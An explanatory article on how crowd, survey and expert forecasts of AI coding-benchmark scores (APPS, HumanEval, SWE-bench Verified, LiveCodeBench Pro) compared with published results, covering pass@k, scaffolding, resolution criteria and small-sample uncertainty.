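# Forecasts of code-generation benchmark scores, from APPS to SWE-bench Verified

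## What do the coding benchmarks measure, and what is a forecast of a score?

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems used to measure how well an AI system writes software. The system receives a description of a task and returns code, and its score is usually the percentage of problems it solves. Since 2021, crowds on forecasting platforms, survey respondents, statisticians and scenario writers have forecast these scores, and published scores have since shown many of the forecasts to be right or wrong. Judging the forecasts takes care, because two laboratories can report quite different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without either making a mistake.

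In a function-level benchmark, such as APPS or HumanEval (both from 2021), the system writes a short, self-contained program or function from a description. In a repository-level benchmark, the system must change an existing code base, usually to fix a reported issue. The best-known example is SWE-bench, from 2023.

Both sorts depend on running the code. An older method, usually BLEU, measures how much the text of an answer overlaps with a reference answer, but programs that look alike can behave differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that programs certain to fail on some input often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. Graders therefore run the program on test inputs that the system has not seen and check the outputs. UK Government BEIS's *APPS*, a public implementation of that benchmark, extracts the Python code from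 the model's reply, runs it in an isolated environment, stops it after 120 seconds, and marks it correct only if it passes every test.

### APPS and HumanEval

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) presents 10,000 problems from public coding sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, half for training and half for testing, sorted into three levels of difficulty. Most programmers with a year or two of experience can answer the introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string. The interview problems need more thought about algorithms and data structures, and the competition problems are as hard as those in the most difficult school and university contests. The test half holds 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems, with an average of 21.2 test cases per problem.

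The paper has two ways of turning test results into a score. For P problems, where problem p has C_p tests:

- Test case average = (1/P) Σ_p (1/C_p) × (number of tests passed on problem p)
- Strict accuracy = (1/P) × (number of problems on which the program passes all C_p tests)

If a model passes all ten tests on one problem and five of ten on another, its test case average is 75% and its strict accuracy is 50%. The gap was proportionally much wider for the models of 2021. The best of them, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, passed 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems but solved only 3.9% of the problems. It solved 0.57% of the interview problems and none of the competition ones. GPT-3, about sixty times larger but without special training on APPS, solved 3 problems out of 5,000. Forecasts of APPS scores concern strict accuracy, so the 15% test case average on introductory problems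 is the wrong baseline for them.

A program can also pass the tests without being correct. Some APPS problems have only two tests, and where the answer is YES or NO, a wrong program can pass both by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 12 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had passed and found 8 false positives. They divided this by the nearly 900 two-test problems in the test set and reported an error rate under 1%. That rate is fair for the benchmark, but GPT-Neo's strict accuracy corresponds to only about 56 solved problems in all, so the 8 false positives are a much larger share of the problems it passed.

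HumanEval is smaller and easier than APPS. Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wrote its 164 problems by hand, each with a function's opening line, a short description of its purpose, and an average of 7.7 tests. They avoided existing problems because their model, Codex, had learned from a large share of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten repositories already contained solutions to contest problems, including some in APPS. So contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data, was a worry from the first year. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem, and 70.2% with 100 programs per problem, when a problem counted as solved if any of them passed.

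### Counting attempts

Those two figures come from the same model on the same problems, and only the number of attempts differs. Pass@k is the standard notation for the share of problems a system solves when it has k attempts at each and needs only one to succeed. Pass@1, or top-1 accuracy, allows one submitted answer per problem.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n (they used 200) and counted the number c that passed. Now imagine picking k of the n at random. There are C(n, k) possible picks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(n − c, k) of those picks contain nothing but failures. The chance of at least one success is therefore

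pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average of this over all problems.

Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs for a problem and c = 3 of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Using the 30% as the chance of success on each try would instead give 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, or about 83%. This second method underestimates pass@k on average because the curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so random error in the estimate of p inflates the average chance of failure.

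A pass@1 score can also be estimated from several samples per problem, which makes it less noisy. For *LiveCodeBench*, a later benchmark of contest problems, Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) generated ten programs per problem and reported the fraction that were correct as pass@1.

A high pass@k at large k is weaker evidence of usefulness than it seems, because it assumes an oracle that knows the hidden tests and picks a passing sample whenever there is one. A version of Codex with further training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the oracle. When the oracle was replaced by picking the sample the model was most confident in, it solved 44.5%.

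The choice of k also changes the score on the introductory problems of APPS by a factor of six. Chen and colleagues report 4.14% for Codex at k = 1, 9.65% at k = 5, 20.20% at k = 100 and 25.02% at k = 1,000. They also report a "filtered pass@1" of 22.78%. APPS problem statements include three worked examples, so Codex could generate 1,000 programs, discard those that failed the examples, and submit one of the rest. This score is harder to classify because it technically counts one submitted answer but depends on 1,000 attempts.

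The choice of k can also change how models rank. In *SWE-rebench V2*, a 2026 collection of repository tasks in many programming languages, GLM-4.7 led Opus-4.5 at pass@1 on a set of 60 Go tasks, by 17.2% to 15.0%, but trailed it at pass@3, by 23.3% to 25.0%. Neither lead means much, because the pass@3 lead is a single task and the 95% confidence interval on GLM-4.7's pass@1 score runs from about 9% to 26%. Still, a forecasting question about which model scores highest would have to resolve according to one of these leads.

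### SWE-bench and its Verified subset

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted problems closer to programmers' everyday work. They started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

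The system receives the text of an issue, which averages 195 words, and a code base, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce an edit. The human solutions change about 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right place. The fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and must now pass, check that the edit solves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass, check that the edit has broken nothing else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

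The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It could not read whole code bases of that size, so a keyword search chose which files to show it. With a typical limit on length, the search found none of the relevant files in almost half the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8%, so the lower score was partly due to the search.

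This surrounding software, which includes the tools, prompts and working loop around a model, is called a scaffold. Elicitation is the broader effort to get the best score from a model, including by using extra computation. Better elicitation can raise a score more than a new model does. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A forecaster in 2023 who considered only how fast models would improve would have left out this roughly tenfold gain.

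OpenAI also noticed that some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one, a solution could pass the hidden test only by producing a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI had hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because their tests might reject correct solutions or their issues were too vague to act on. OpenAI then kept as many of the remaining long tasks as it could and chose the rest of the 500 at random.

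GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best open scaffold, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Some of that increase may come from an easier mix of tasks, since developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes. But OpenAI reported that scores also rose among tasks of equal difficulty, which is expected if the screening removed impossible tasks rather than just hard ones. That interpretation seems reasonable, though later audits found faults that the screening had missed.

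All these first scores are now out of date, and by 2025 the leading systems solved most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The early scores matter because they were the ones available to forecasters at the time.

Even with the tasks fixed, a model can have several scores on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench leaderboard includes both simple loops around a single model and systems that make several attempts and review them. A separate listing uses the same minimal set-up for every model, but results from different versions of that set-up are not always comparable. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, using a scaffold it substantially upgraded in February 2026. Scores on APPS also vary. UK Government BEIS lists two for GPT-4 on introductory problems, 34.97% from an outside paper that did not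 state the model version and 58% from its own run on 50 problems.

### The parts of a numerical forecast

A usable forecast therefore has to specify more than a number. On Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores predictions, a forecaster answers a numerical question with a probability distribution over the possible values. Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (2016), which announced this format, describes the forecaster as spreading a fixed amount of probability, narrowly if fairly certain and widely if not. Three points summarise the distribution. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The 25th and 75th percentiles bound the quartile range, which should contain the outcome half the time. Some surveys and models instead state an 80% credible interval, which should contain it four times in five. Since both kinds of range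 should sometimes miss, it takes a series of forecasts to show whether the ranges were the right width.

A forecasting question has a closing date, after which nobody can change a forecast, and a date or period that the answer refers to. It also has written criteria for what counts and, ideally, a named source that settles the answer. The official decision under those criteria is called the resolution. If the facts stay unclear, or if the question turns out not to cover what happened, Metaculus cancels the question and scores nobody.

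A question on APPS shows how much the criteria matter. In a group of questions covering 2022 to 2025, Metaculus asked how high the best top-1 accuracy on the introductory problems would go. Six forecasters answered for 2022, with a median of 11.9% and a quartile range of 6.5% to 19.5%. Codex's 2021 score was below that range at k = 1, inside it at k = 5, and above it at k = 100. The phrase "top-1" rules out the scores at k = 5 and k = 100, but it does not obviously rule out the filtered score of 22.78%, which is also above the range. The forecast could therefore have looked too high or too low for the same model, depending on how the person resolving the question read that phrase.

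Some questions fix the score and leave the date open. In a 2021 Metaculus question, 139 forecasters predicted when an AI would be able to solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems "on its first try". Their median was 2027, with quartiles of 2025 and 2029. Errors in such forecasts are measured in years, so they can't be compared directly with errors in percentage points.

Forecasts also differ by source. Members of a platform crowd can revise their numbers until the question closes, and Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A crowd forecast therefore needs a date, because a forecast from the last week is usually much easier to make than one from the opening week. The crowds can be very small (APPS had six forecasters), and their track record builds slowly. Prieto (2023) studied 111 questions on AI progress that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned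 from Metaculus in 2019, of which only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

A one-off survey collects everyone's answers at about the same time and doesn't update them. This makes the comparison with the outcome cleaner, but the answers can't reflect later news. The survey's range may show how much people's best guesses differ or how uncertain each person is, so readers have to check which one it reports.

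A statistical extrapolation fits a curve to past scores and extends it. Anyone with the same data can repeat it, but choosing the curve takes judgement. A straight line through percentages will eventually pass 100%, so modellers tend to prefer an S-shaped curve, and then they must guess where it levels off. A scenario is a story about how AI development might go, and it may include a benchmark score with a date. The score often comes without a range, so readers can later measure how far off it was but can't tell whether the scenario's author was too confident.

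## How did the crowd's APPS forecasts compare with the results?

On 20 August 2022, Metaculus opened a group of four questions on the introductory problems of APPS, one for each year from 2022 to 2025. Three now have official results. The crowd's median was too high for 2022 and too low for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Median forecast | Quartile range | Official result | Result minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
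| 2022 | 11.9% | 6.5–19.5% | 7.08% | −4.8 points |
| 2023 | 42.5% | 32.9–54.6% | 54.5% | +12.0 points |
| 2024 | 73.4% | 67.9–79.8% | 87.2% | +13.8 points |
| 2025 | 84.2% | 76.3–91.4% | none yet | – |

The 2022 and 2023 results both fell just inside the quartile range, with the 2023 result a tenth of a point below the upper quartile. The 2024 result was more than seven points above the range.

The crowd behind these forecasts was very small. Metaculus had six forecasters on the 2022 question and seven on the 2023 question. The whole group of questions had nine around the end of 2024 and 23 by November 2025, the latter according to a list of similar questions beside romeodean's *What will be the best score on the InterCode (Bash) benchmark* (2024), which also gives the 2024 result. With only six or seven people, one newcomer with a strong opinion can move the median by several points.

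The forecasts also came late. Metaculus displays a crowd's latest distribution, so the figures for 2022 and 2023 are almost certainly the last ones before each question closed, and they may differ a lot from what people thought in August 2022. Metaculus also gives each crowd a baseline score, averaged over the time the question was open, which is positive if the crowd did better than an even spread of probability over the allowed range. The crowd scored 55.1 for 2022 but −1.0 for 2023, even though its final 2023 distribution had a fair amount of probability near 54.5% and should have scored well above zero on its own. So the earlier 2023 forecasts were probably worse, most likely because they gave little weight to results near 54.5%.

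The figures for 2024 and 2025 date from January 2025. The 73.4% for 2024 was therefore an estimate made after the year had ended but before Metaculus had posted the answer.

### Where did the 2022 result come from?

The 7.08% most likely comes from *CodeRL* (2022), which used reinforcement learning to train CodeT5, a fairly small language model for code. *CodeRL* claimed a new record on APPS, with a pass@1 of 2.69% over all three levels of difficulty. That is consistent with a score of 7.08% on introductory problems, which make up a fifth of the test set and so would contribute about 1.4 points to the overall score. The other 1.3 points would then come from the interview and competition problems, at an average of about 1.6%, which is plausible because those problems are much harder.

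If this is right, the official result for 2022 was public before the question opened. Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on APPS*, a leaderboard rebuilt from an archive, dates *CodeRL* to 5 July 2022. With a median of 11.9%, the forecasters therefore allowed for some improvement over the rest of the year, but officially there was none.

However, much higher scores were also public. The best known is from *CodeT*, which the leaderboard dates to 21 July 2022. *CodeT* used code-davinci-002, a later and stronger version of Codex, to write test cases and 50 candidate programs for each APPS problem. It then ran the programs on the tests and submitted one from the group whose members agreed best with the tests and with each other. HyperAI's *Code Generation On Apps*, another copy of the leaderboard, lists *CodeT*'s score on introductory problems as 47.3%, almost seven times the official figure.

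This result could reasonably be left out because, like Codex's filtered pass@1, it counts one submitted answer that the system chose from many. *CodeRL* also scored higher when it filtered a large number of samples before submitting one, rising from 2.69% to 8.48% over all difficulty levels.

Excluding filtered results doesn't bring the answer down to the official 7.08%. Without filtering, code-davinci-002 scored 31.92% on the introductory problems according to Papers With Code 2, and 29.3% according to *CodeChain* (2023), a later paper that compared several methods on APPS. Both scores would count as top-1 accuracy on a strict reading, and both are more than four times the official result.

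Whoever resolved the question may have relied on *CodeRL*'s claim to the record, or the 31.92% may not have been available in time. Leaderboards tend to list a score under the date of a paper's first version, even when the score was added in a revision. *CodeT* seems to contain more than one set of APPS results, because it describes a gain of 7.4 points on introductory problems, while the gap between 31.92% and 47.3% is 15.4 points. If the higher numbers were public by the end of December 2022, about 30% looks like a better answer than 7.08%.

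HyperAI's leaderboard would not have settled the matter, because it has visible errors. It lists *CodeRL* at 20% on introductory problems. Those problems are a fifth of the test set, so *CodeRL* would have scored at least 4% overall, but its unfiltered score was 2.69%. The leaderboard also shows *CodeRL* doing better on competition problems than on introductory ones, and lists a system based on GPT-4 at 1.3% on introductory problems.

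Scores from different papers are not always comparable either. *RLTF* (2023), which also trained CodeT5 with reinforcement learning, notes that the figures for PPOCoder, a rival method, differ between PPOCoder's own paper and *CodeRL*. PPOCoder's developers had not released their APPS code, so the discrepancy was hard to explain. *RLTF* also had to rebuild one step of *CodeRL* from its written description. This step, "critic sampling", uses extra generated programs to improve the final ones, and in the rebuilt version a pass@1 score required five programs per problem. So even the 7.08% may not strictly be a score for one attempt.

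The forecast for 2022 looks very different depending on which score one accepts:

- With 7.08%, the median was 4.8 points too high and the result was inside the quartile range.
- With the leaderboard's 20% for *CodeRL*, the median was 8.1 points too low and the result was just above the range.
- With code-davinci-002's unfiltered 29.3% or 31.92%, the median was 17 to 20 points too low.
- With *CodeT*'s 47.3%, the median was 35 points too low.

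### The 2023 result

The 54.5% for 2023 probably comes from using GPT-3.5 with *CodeChain*, a method published in October of that year. *CodeChain* prompts the model to write programs made of small sub-modules, and filters the programs using the public tests in the problem statement. It then groups similar sub-modules, picks a representative from each group, and prompts the model to write new programs that reuse or adapt these representatives. The paper tested up to five rounds of revision.

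Filtering the final programs as well raised the method's score on introductory problems to 62.72%. GPT-3.5 with *CodeT*'s selection method scored 61.52%. Both scores are above the forecast's upper quartile of 54.6%, so counting filtered scores would have put the result outside the interquartile range instead of just inside it.

Choosing 54.5% over 62.72% is consistent with a rule against picking from the final programs, but that rule is slightly odd. *CodeChain*'s unfiltered score still benefits from earlier rounds, when the system generated many programs and used the public tests to decide which ones to build on. *CodeT* also generates many programs and runs tests on them, mainly differing in that it does this once, at the end. Anyone who thought *CodeT* had too much help in 2022 therefore has some reason to object to *CodeChain*'s unfiltered score in 2023.

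Other candidates are harder to use. *CodeChain* reports 71.07% on introductory problems with GPT-4, but in the same comparison its method scored only 31.67% with GPT-3.5, far below the usual 54.5%, so the problems must have been a different selection. Papers With Code 2 lists 68.44% for MoTCoder-32B-V1.5, a model trained to write modular code, and dates it 26 December 2023, but the "V1.5" suggests that this version appeared in a later revision of the paper. UK Government BEIS lists two scores for plain GPT-4, one below the crowd's median (34.97%) and one above it (58%).

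The median forecast of 42.5% was too low on most of these readings, and every published figure for methods built around GPT-3.5 is higher. To conclude otherwise, one would have to exclude all of those methods and also use the lower of the two GPT-4 scores.

If 47.3% had counted for 2022, the record at the start of 2023 would already have been above the forecasters' eventual median for that year, and a record can't go down. So they either shared the narrow definition or didn't know about *CodeT*. Their forecast of 42.5% would have seemed bold against the official starting point of 7.08%, since it implied a sixfold improvement in a year, but it was a forecast of fairly ordinary progress from code-davinci-002's score of about 30%.

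### The 2024 result

The 87.2% for 2024 is easier to trace because it is the top score on both copies of the leaderboard. Lei, Chang and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Planning-Driven Programming* for LPW, a workflow they built around GPT-4o.

LPW first has the model write a plan in ordinary language. The model then works through the plan on the visible tests (the examples it is allowed to see), recording what each step should produce, and revises the plan if the final answers are wrong. Next the model writes a program and adds print statements to it, and LPW runs this version on the visible tests. If it fails one, the model compares what each step produced with what the plan predicted and uses the differences to repair the program. Planning and repair can each take up to 12 rounds. LPW runs a program on the hidden tests only if it passes all the visible ones, and otherwise records a failure.

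This counts as top-1 accuracy because LPW submits one program without access to the hidden tests. But LPW does much more than make a single attempt, using roughly 145,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per APPS problem, as calculated from the ratio of accuracy to cost in the paper. Across all levels of difficulty, Lei and colleagues report 62.6% for LPW and 41.7% for GPT-4o writing programs directly, so about a third of LPW's score came from the workflow. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-4o did worse than LPW when Lei and colleagues gave it the same token budget and let it keep writing new programs until one passed the visible tests.

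A bigger issue is that Lei and colleagues used only 139 of the 5,000 problems in the APPS test set. HyperAI lists LPW's scores as 87.2% on introductory problems, 65.2% on interview problems and 34.8% on competition problems. These scores match 41 correct out of 47, 30 out of 46 and 16 out of 46, which add up to 87 out of 139, the overall 62.6%. So the official result for 2024 seems to depend on 47 introductory problems, each worth about two percentage points.

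If those 47 problems were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for LPW's true score would run from about 75% to 94%. The whole interval is above the crowd's median of 73.4%, so chance in the selection of problems is unlikely to explain why the median was too low. It could explain why the result was above the quartile range, which reached 79.8%. A resolver who insisted on the full test set would have had to use the next entry on the leaderboard, MoTCoder's 68.44%. If that score was out by the end of 2024 and no better one existed elsewhere, the crowd's median was about 5 points too high.

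The miss also seems to have come more from inattention than from poor prediction. Papers With Code 2 dates Lei and colleagues' paper to 21 November 2024, yet Metaculus still displayed 73.4% in February 2025. The January forecast for 2025 has the same problem. Its median of 84.2% was below a score that had apparently been published two months earlier, and the 2025 record could hardly be lower than the 2024 one. With so few participants, quite possibly nobody had looked at the leaderboard that winter. The 2024 result is therefore decent evidence that small crowds don't keep their forecasts up to date, but weak evidence that forecasters underestimate progress in AI.

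The source of the official results also seems to have changed. The 2024 result is the leaderboard's best score, but the two earlier results, 7.08% and 54.5%, don't appear on the archived copies. If Metaculus had used the highest entry on HyperAI's copy for every year, going by the dates of the papers, the results would have been 47.3%, 68.44% and 87.2%. The medians would then have been too low every year, by 35, 26 and then 14 points. In the official record, the first forecast was too high and the next two were too low, partly because the standards for what counted changed.

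### The open question for 2025

As of June 2026, Metaculus had still not resolved the 2025 question. The crowd eventually took the new record into account. In March 2025, Metaculus's headline figure for the group of questions was 91.6%, apparently the median for 2025. If 87.2% remains the best acceptable score, the January median of 84.2% was 3 points too low and the March median was 4.4 points too high.

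Higher scores may exist. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a best pass@1 of 91.2% for APPS, but it doesn't make clear which problems this covers. Its separate entry for introductory problems has a best pass rate of 85.18%, and a third entry, for the APPS test set, has an introductory score of only 56.3%. Nobody could use these scores to settle the question without checking the papers behind them. The leaderboard that seems to have supplied the 2024 result is available only in archived copies, which probably makes resolving the 2025 question less appealing.

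### When will an AI solve 80% of the competition problems?

The older Metaculus question, on when an AI will solve over 80% of competition-level problems on its first try, opened on 18 June 2021. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu included the APPS version of this threshold in a bet they offered in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, and they defined it carefully. A public document had to report an average top-1 strict accuracy above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS. An ensemble of models would count, but generating several outputs and selecting the best would not. They also excluded results that broke the rules in the original APPS paper, or that came from a system with test problems in its training data.

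A score of 80% on APPS was one of seven events in the bet, along with a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash dishes. Barnett and Besiroglu bet at even odds that no more than one of the seven would happen by the start of 2026. The person whose earlier post had prompted the bet replied that only two seemed likely, the APPS score and a threshold on a test of general knowledge. Barnett and Besiroglu both conceded during 2023. Barnett first changed his mind substantially after a breakthrough on a mathematics benchmark, so the concessions are not evidence that anyone had reached 80% on APPS. In a retrospective, he wrote that he should have noticed that incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests, which made the threshold easier to reach than it sounded.

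The Metaculus crowd for the 80% question is much larger than the one for introductory problems, but its forecast barely moved in 2025:

| When displayed | Median | Quartile range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18 March 2027 | 25 June 2025 – 3 February 2030 | 138 |
| Early July 2025 | 8 April 2027 | 31 July 2025 – 7 November 2029 | 139 |
| Late July 2025 | 5 April 2027 | 21 July 2025 – 12 November 2029 | 140 |
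| October 2025 | 26 May 2027 | 27 September 2025 – 21 February 2030 | 141 |

The figures for February and July are from Metaculus, including its early July and late July pages. Those for October appear beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024). Over these eight months the median date moved ten weeks later, and the number of forecasters grew by three. By October the lower quartile was in late September, so the crowd gave a 25% probability that the threshold had already been reached by then, even though the question was still open. Many forecasters had probably made their forecasts years earlier and never updated them, though some may have thought that Metaculus had missed a qualifying score.

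No published score comes close to the threshold. The best on HyperAI's list is LPW's 34.8%, or about 16 problems out of 46, and Wizwand listed a best pass@1 of 38% on the competition problems in June 2026. But these scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do, because the strongest general model on HyperAI's list is GPT-4o, from May 2024, and none of the leading models released since then appears there. For the question to resolve under terms like Barnett and Besiroglu's, somebody would have to run a current model on the 1,000 competition problems, show that it hadn't trained on them, and publish the score. The training-data condition may now be the hardest to meet, because APPS has been public since 2021.

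## How did forecasts on other short programming problems turn out?

No other test of short programs seems to have a yearly series of crowd forecasts like the one for APPS. Forecasts on these tests come from separate questions, answered under quite different rules by groups ranging from eight traders to several hundred forecasters.

### HumanEval and LiveCodeBench

The biggest gap in the record is HumanEval. Laboratories quoted it more than any other function-level benchmark, yet Metaculus seems never to have had a question about its scores. Some forecasts may survive in researchers' posts or on small betting markets, but there is no well-known one to compare with the results. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in 2021, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a score of 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

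The 63-point rise in HumanEval scores over three years would have been hard to forecast. Forecasts would have been easy to check, though, because new models usually came with a HumanEval score. Forecasters predicted APPS scores instead, and far fewer laboratories ran APPS, which is a large part of why its results are so hard to determine. HumanEval forecasters might not have guessed too low, since APPS forecasters officially guessed too high in the first year.

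At least one forecasting question about LiveCodeBench, the later collection of contest problems, is still open. It is on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The question, *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025), resolves to the first year in which LiveCodeBench's public leaderboard shows that score at pass@1. The best score in July 2025 was 80.2%, from OpenAI's o4-mini-high. By September 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard*, which is separate from the official one, was 90.52%, from Claude Fable 5.1. The next ten models scored within three points of it, and Vals AI now lists the benchmark as archived.

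A score of 95% may therefore go unreported even if some model could reach it. Researchers are already replacing the problems. *BenchEvolver* (2026) counted 57 of 80 hard LiveCodeBench problems as saturated for frontier models and generated harder variants of such problems. On a set of 91 problems that combines the new variants with original hard ones, GPT-5.5 solved 62.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 27.5%.

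### An expert panel on LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a harder benchmark from a different team. Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the ICPC, a contest for university teams. They keep adding new problems and try to collect each one before anyone has published a solution.

The problems fall into three groups by Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem that has their own rating. Problems rated up to 2000 are Easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 are Medium, and those above 3000 are Hard. More than 99.9% of participants can't solve the Hard problems, and sometimes even the strongest contestants can't.

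In June 2025 none of the 20 models in the paper's main table had solved a single Hard problem. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 617 |

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its regular panel on AI for forecasts on the Hard problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, though some may not have answered this question. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

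Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best accuracy by any AI system on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast was at least 19 points too low for 2026 and cannot be too high for 2030.

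Those percentages are based on very few problems. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the set had 15 Hard problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the top four models had solved one each, or 6.7%. The median expert therefore predicted about two solved problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 has solved so far. If the 15 were a random sample of Hard problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true solve rate would be about 15% to 58%.

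The commenter also argued that GPT-5.2's gain was smaller than it looked, because the four earlier models had together solved three different problems and GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. This is a fair point about what AI systems could do collectively, but it compares one model's score with the combined score of four. To get three out of 15 from the earlier models, a user would have needed to run all four and know which answer was right each time, just as a user would need to identify the correct sample to benefit from a high pass@k. The panel's question was about the best single score, which rose from one to five.

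The question's rule also favours high results. New problems arrive every quarter, and the institute accepts that models may score below 33% on later sets, but a lower score doesn't cancel a higher one. Later sets could easily be harder, because the "Hard" category has no upper limit on difficulty and a few exceptionally difficult problems make a big difference in a set of 15. Models may also have had more chance to train on published solutions to the older problems.

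With sets this small, the best score will often be partly luck. A model that could solve 20% of Hard problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six. If four such models each took an independent set of 15, at least one would solve five or more about half the time. Anyone forecasting the record should have raised their estimate to allow for this, and 14% left little room for it.

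The experts had a harder problem in that scores near zero contain almost no trend. Ratings give a better idea of what was coming. Under the usual formula, a contestant with rating R solves a problem with rating D with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

At o4-mini-high's rating of 2116, the chance of solving a problem rated 3000 is about 0.6%. It rises to 5% at a rating of 2500 and 34% at 2887. So a model can gain nearly 400 points and still fail almost every Hard problem, then gain nearly 400 more and solve a third of the easiest ones. The formula is only a rough guide for AI systems, because Zheng and colleagues found that AI systems' ratings vary much more between types of problem than people's do. But it does explain how steady progress could look like no progress on the Hard problems until quite late.

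Newer results don't show how far the record has moved. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a third-party list, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a rating of 2887 but no percentage for Hard problems. By the formula above, the model's expected score on Hard problems would be below 34%, because they are all rated above 3000. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports accuracy on two quarterly sets from the first half of 2025, but only for Easy and Medium problems. So 33% is a minimum for the eventual answer, and the record may already be higher.

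Forecasters also disagreed widely. The top quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by the end of 2030, nearly double the median expert's figure. The institute's summary doesn't include the superforecasters' median or any figures from its survey of the public, so readers can't tell from it whether either group did better than the experts for 2026. The institute mentions an earlier study in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

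### Did crowds also underestimate AI in programming contests?

Forecasters on contest questions usually estimate the probability of an event, so they can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. The crowd's final probability that an AI would win a Codeforces contest in 2024 was 0.8% on RyanBeck's Metaculus question, which resolved No. Nearly 490 people forecast on that question, compared with six or seven on the early APPS questions, probably because it was part of a popular annual prediction contest.

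The crowd forecast 0.8% at the end of the year, when an AI had little time left to win. Its time-averaged baseline score, 89.8, is a rough guide to its earlier forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the score at any moment is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the crowd gave to the actual outcome. A constant forecast of 0.8% would have scored about 99, whereas 89.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for an AI win.

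That is still a good forecast, but a single No is weak evidence about a crowd's accuracy, since a steady forecast of 2% or 15% would also have looked sensible afterwards. The question does show that a fairly large crowd rightly gave a dramatic achievement in AI a low probability.

Forecasters were much more confident about the IOI, though apparently only 17 traders took part. In February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* put the chance of this happening before 2026 at 87%. The AI had to enter the current year's contest with the same time limits as the human contestants, without internet access and without having trained on the problems. It could use any amount of computing power.

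OpenAI's system had narrowly missed a bronze medal at the 2024 contest, so traders were expecting a large improvement. They seem to have been right. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system scored at gold-medal level in 2025. An OpenAI researcher said it ranked sixth compared with the 330 human participants. About one contestant in twelve gets a gold medal, so sixth place is well within the gold range. The market was due to follow the resolution of a matching Metaculus question, which also depended on whether OpenAI had met the other conditions.

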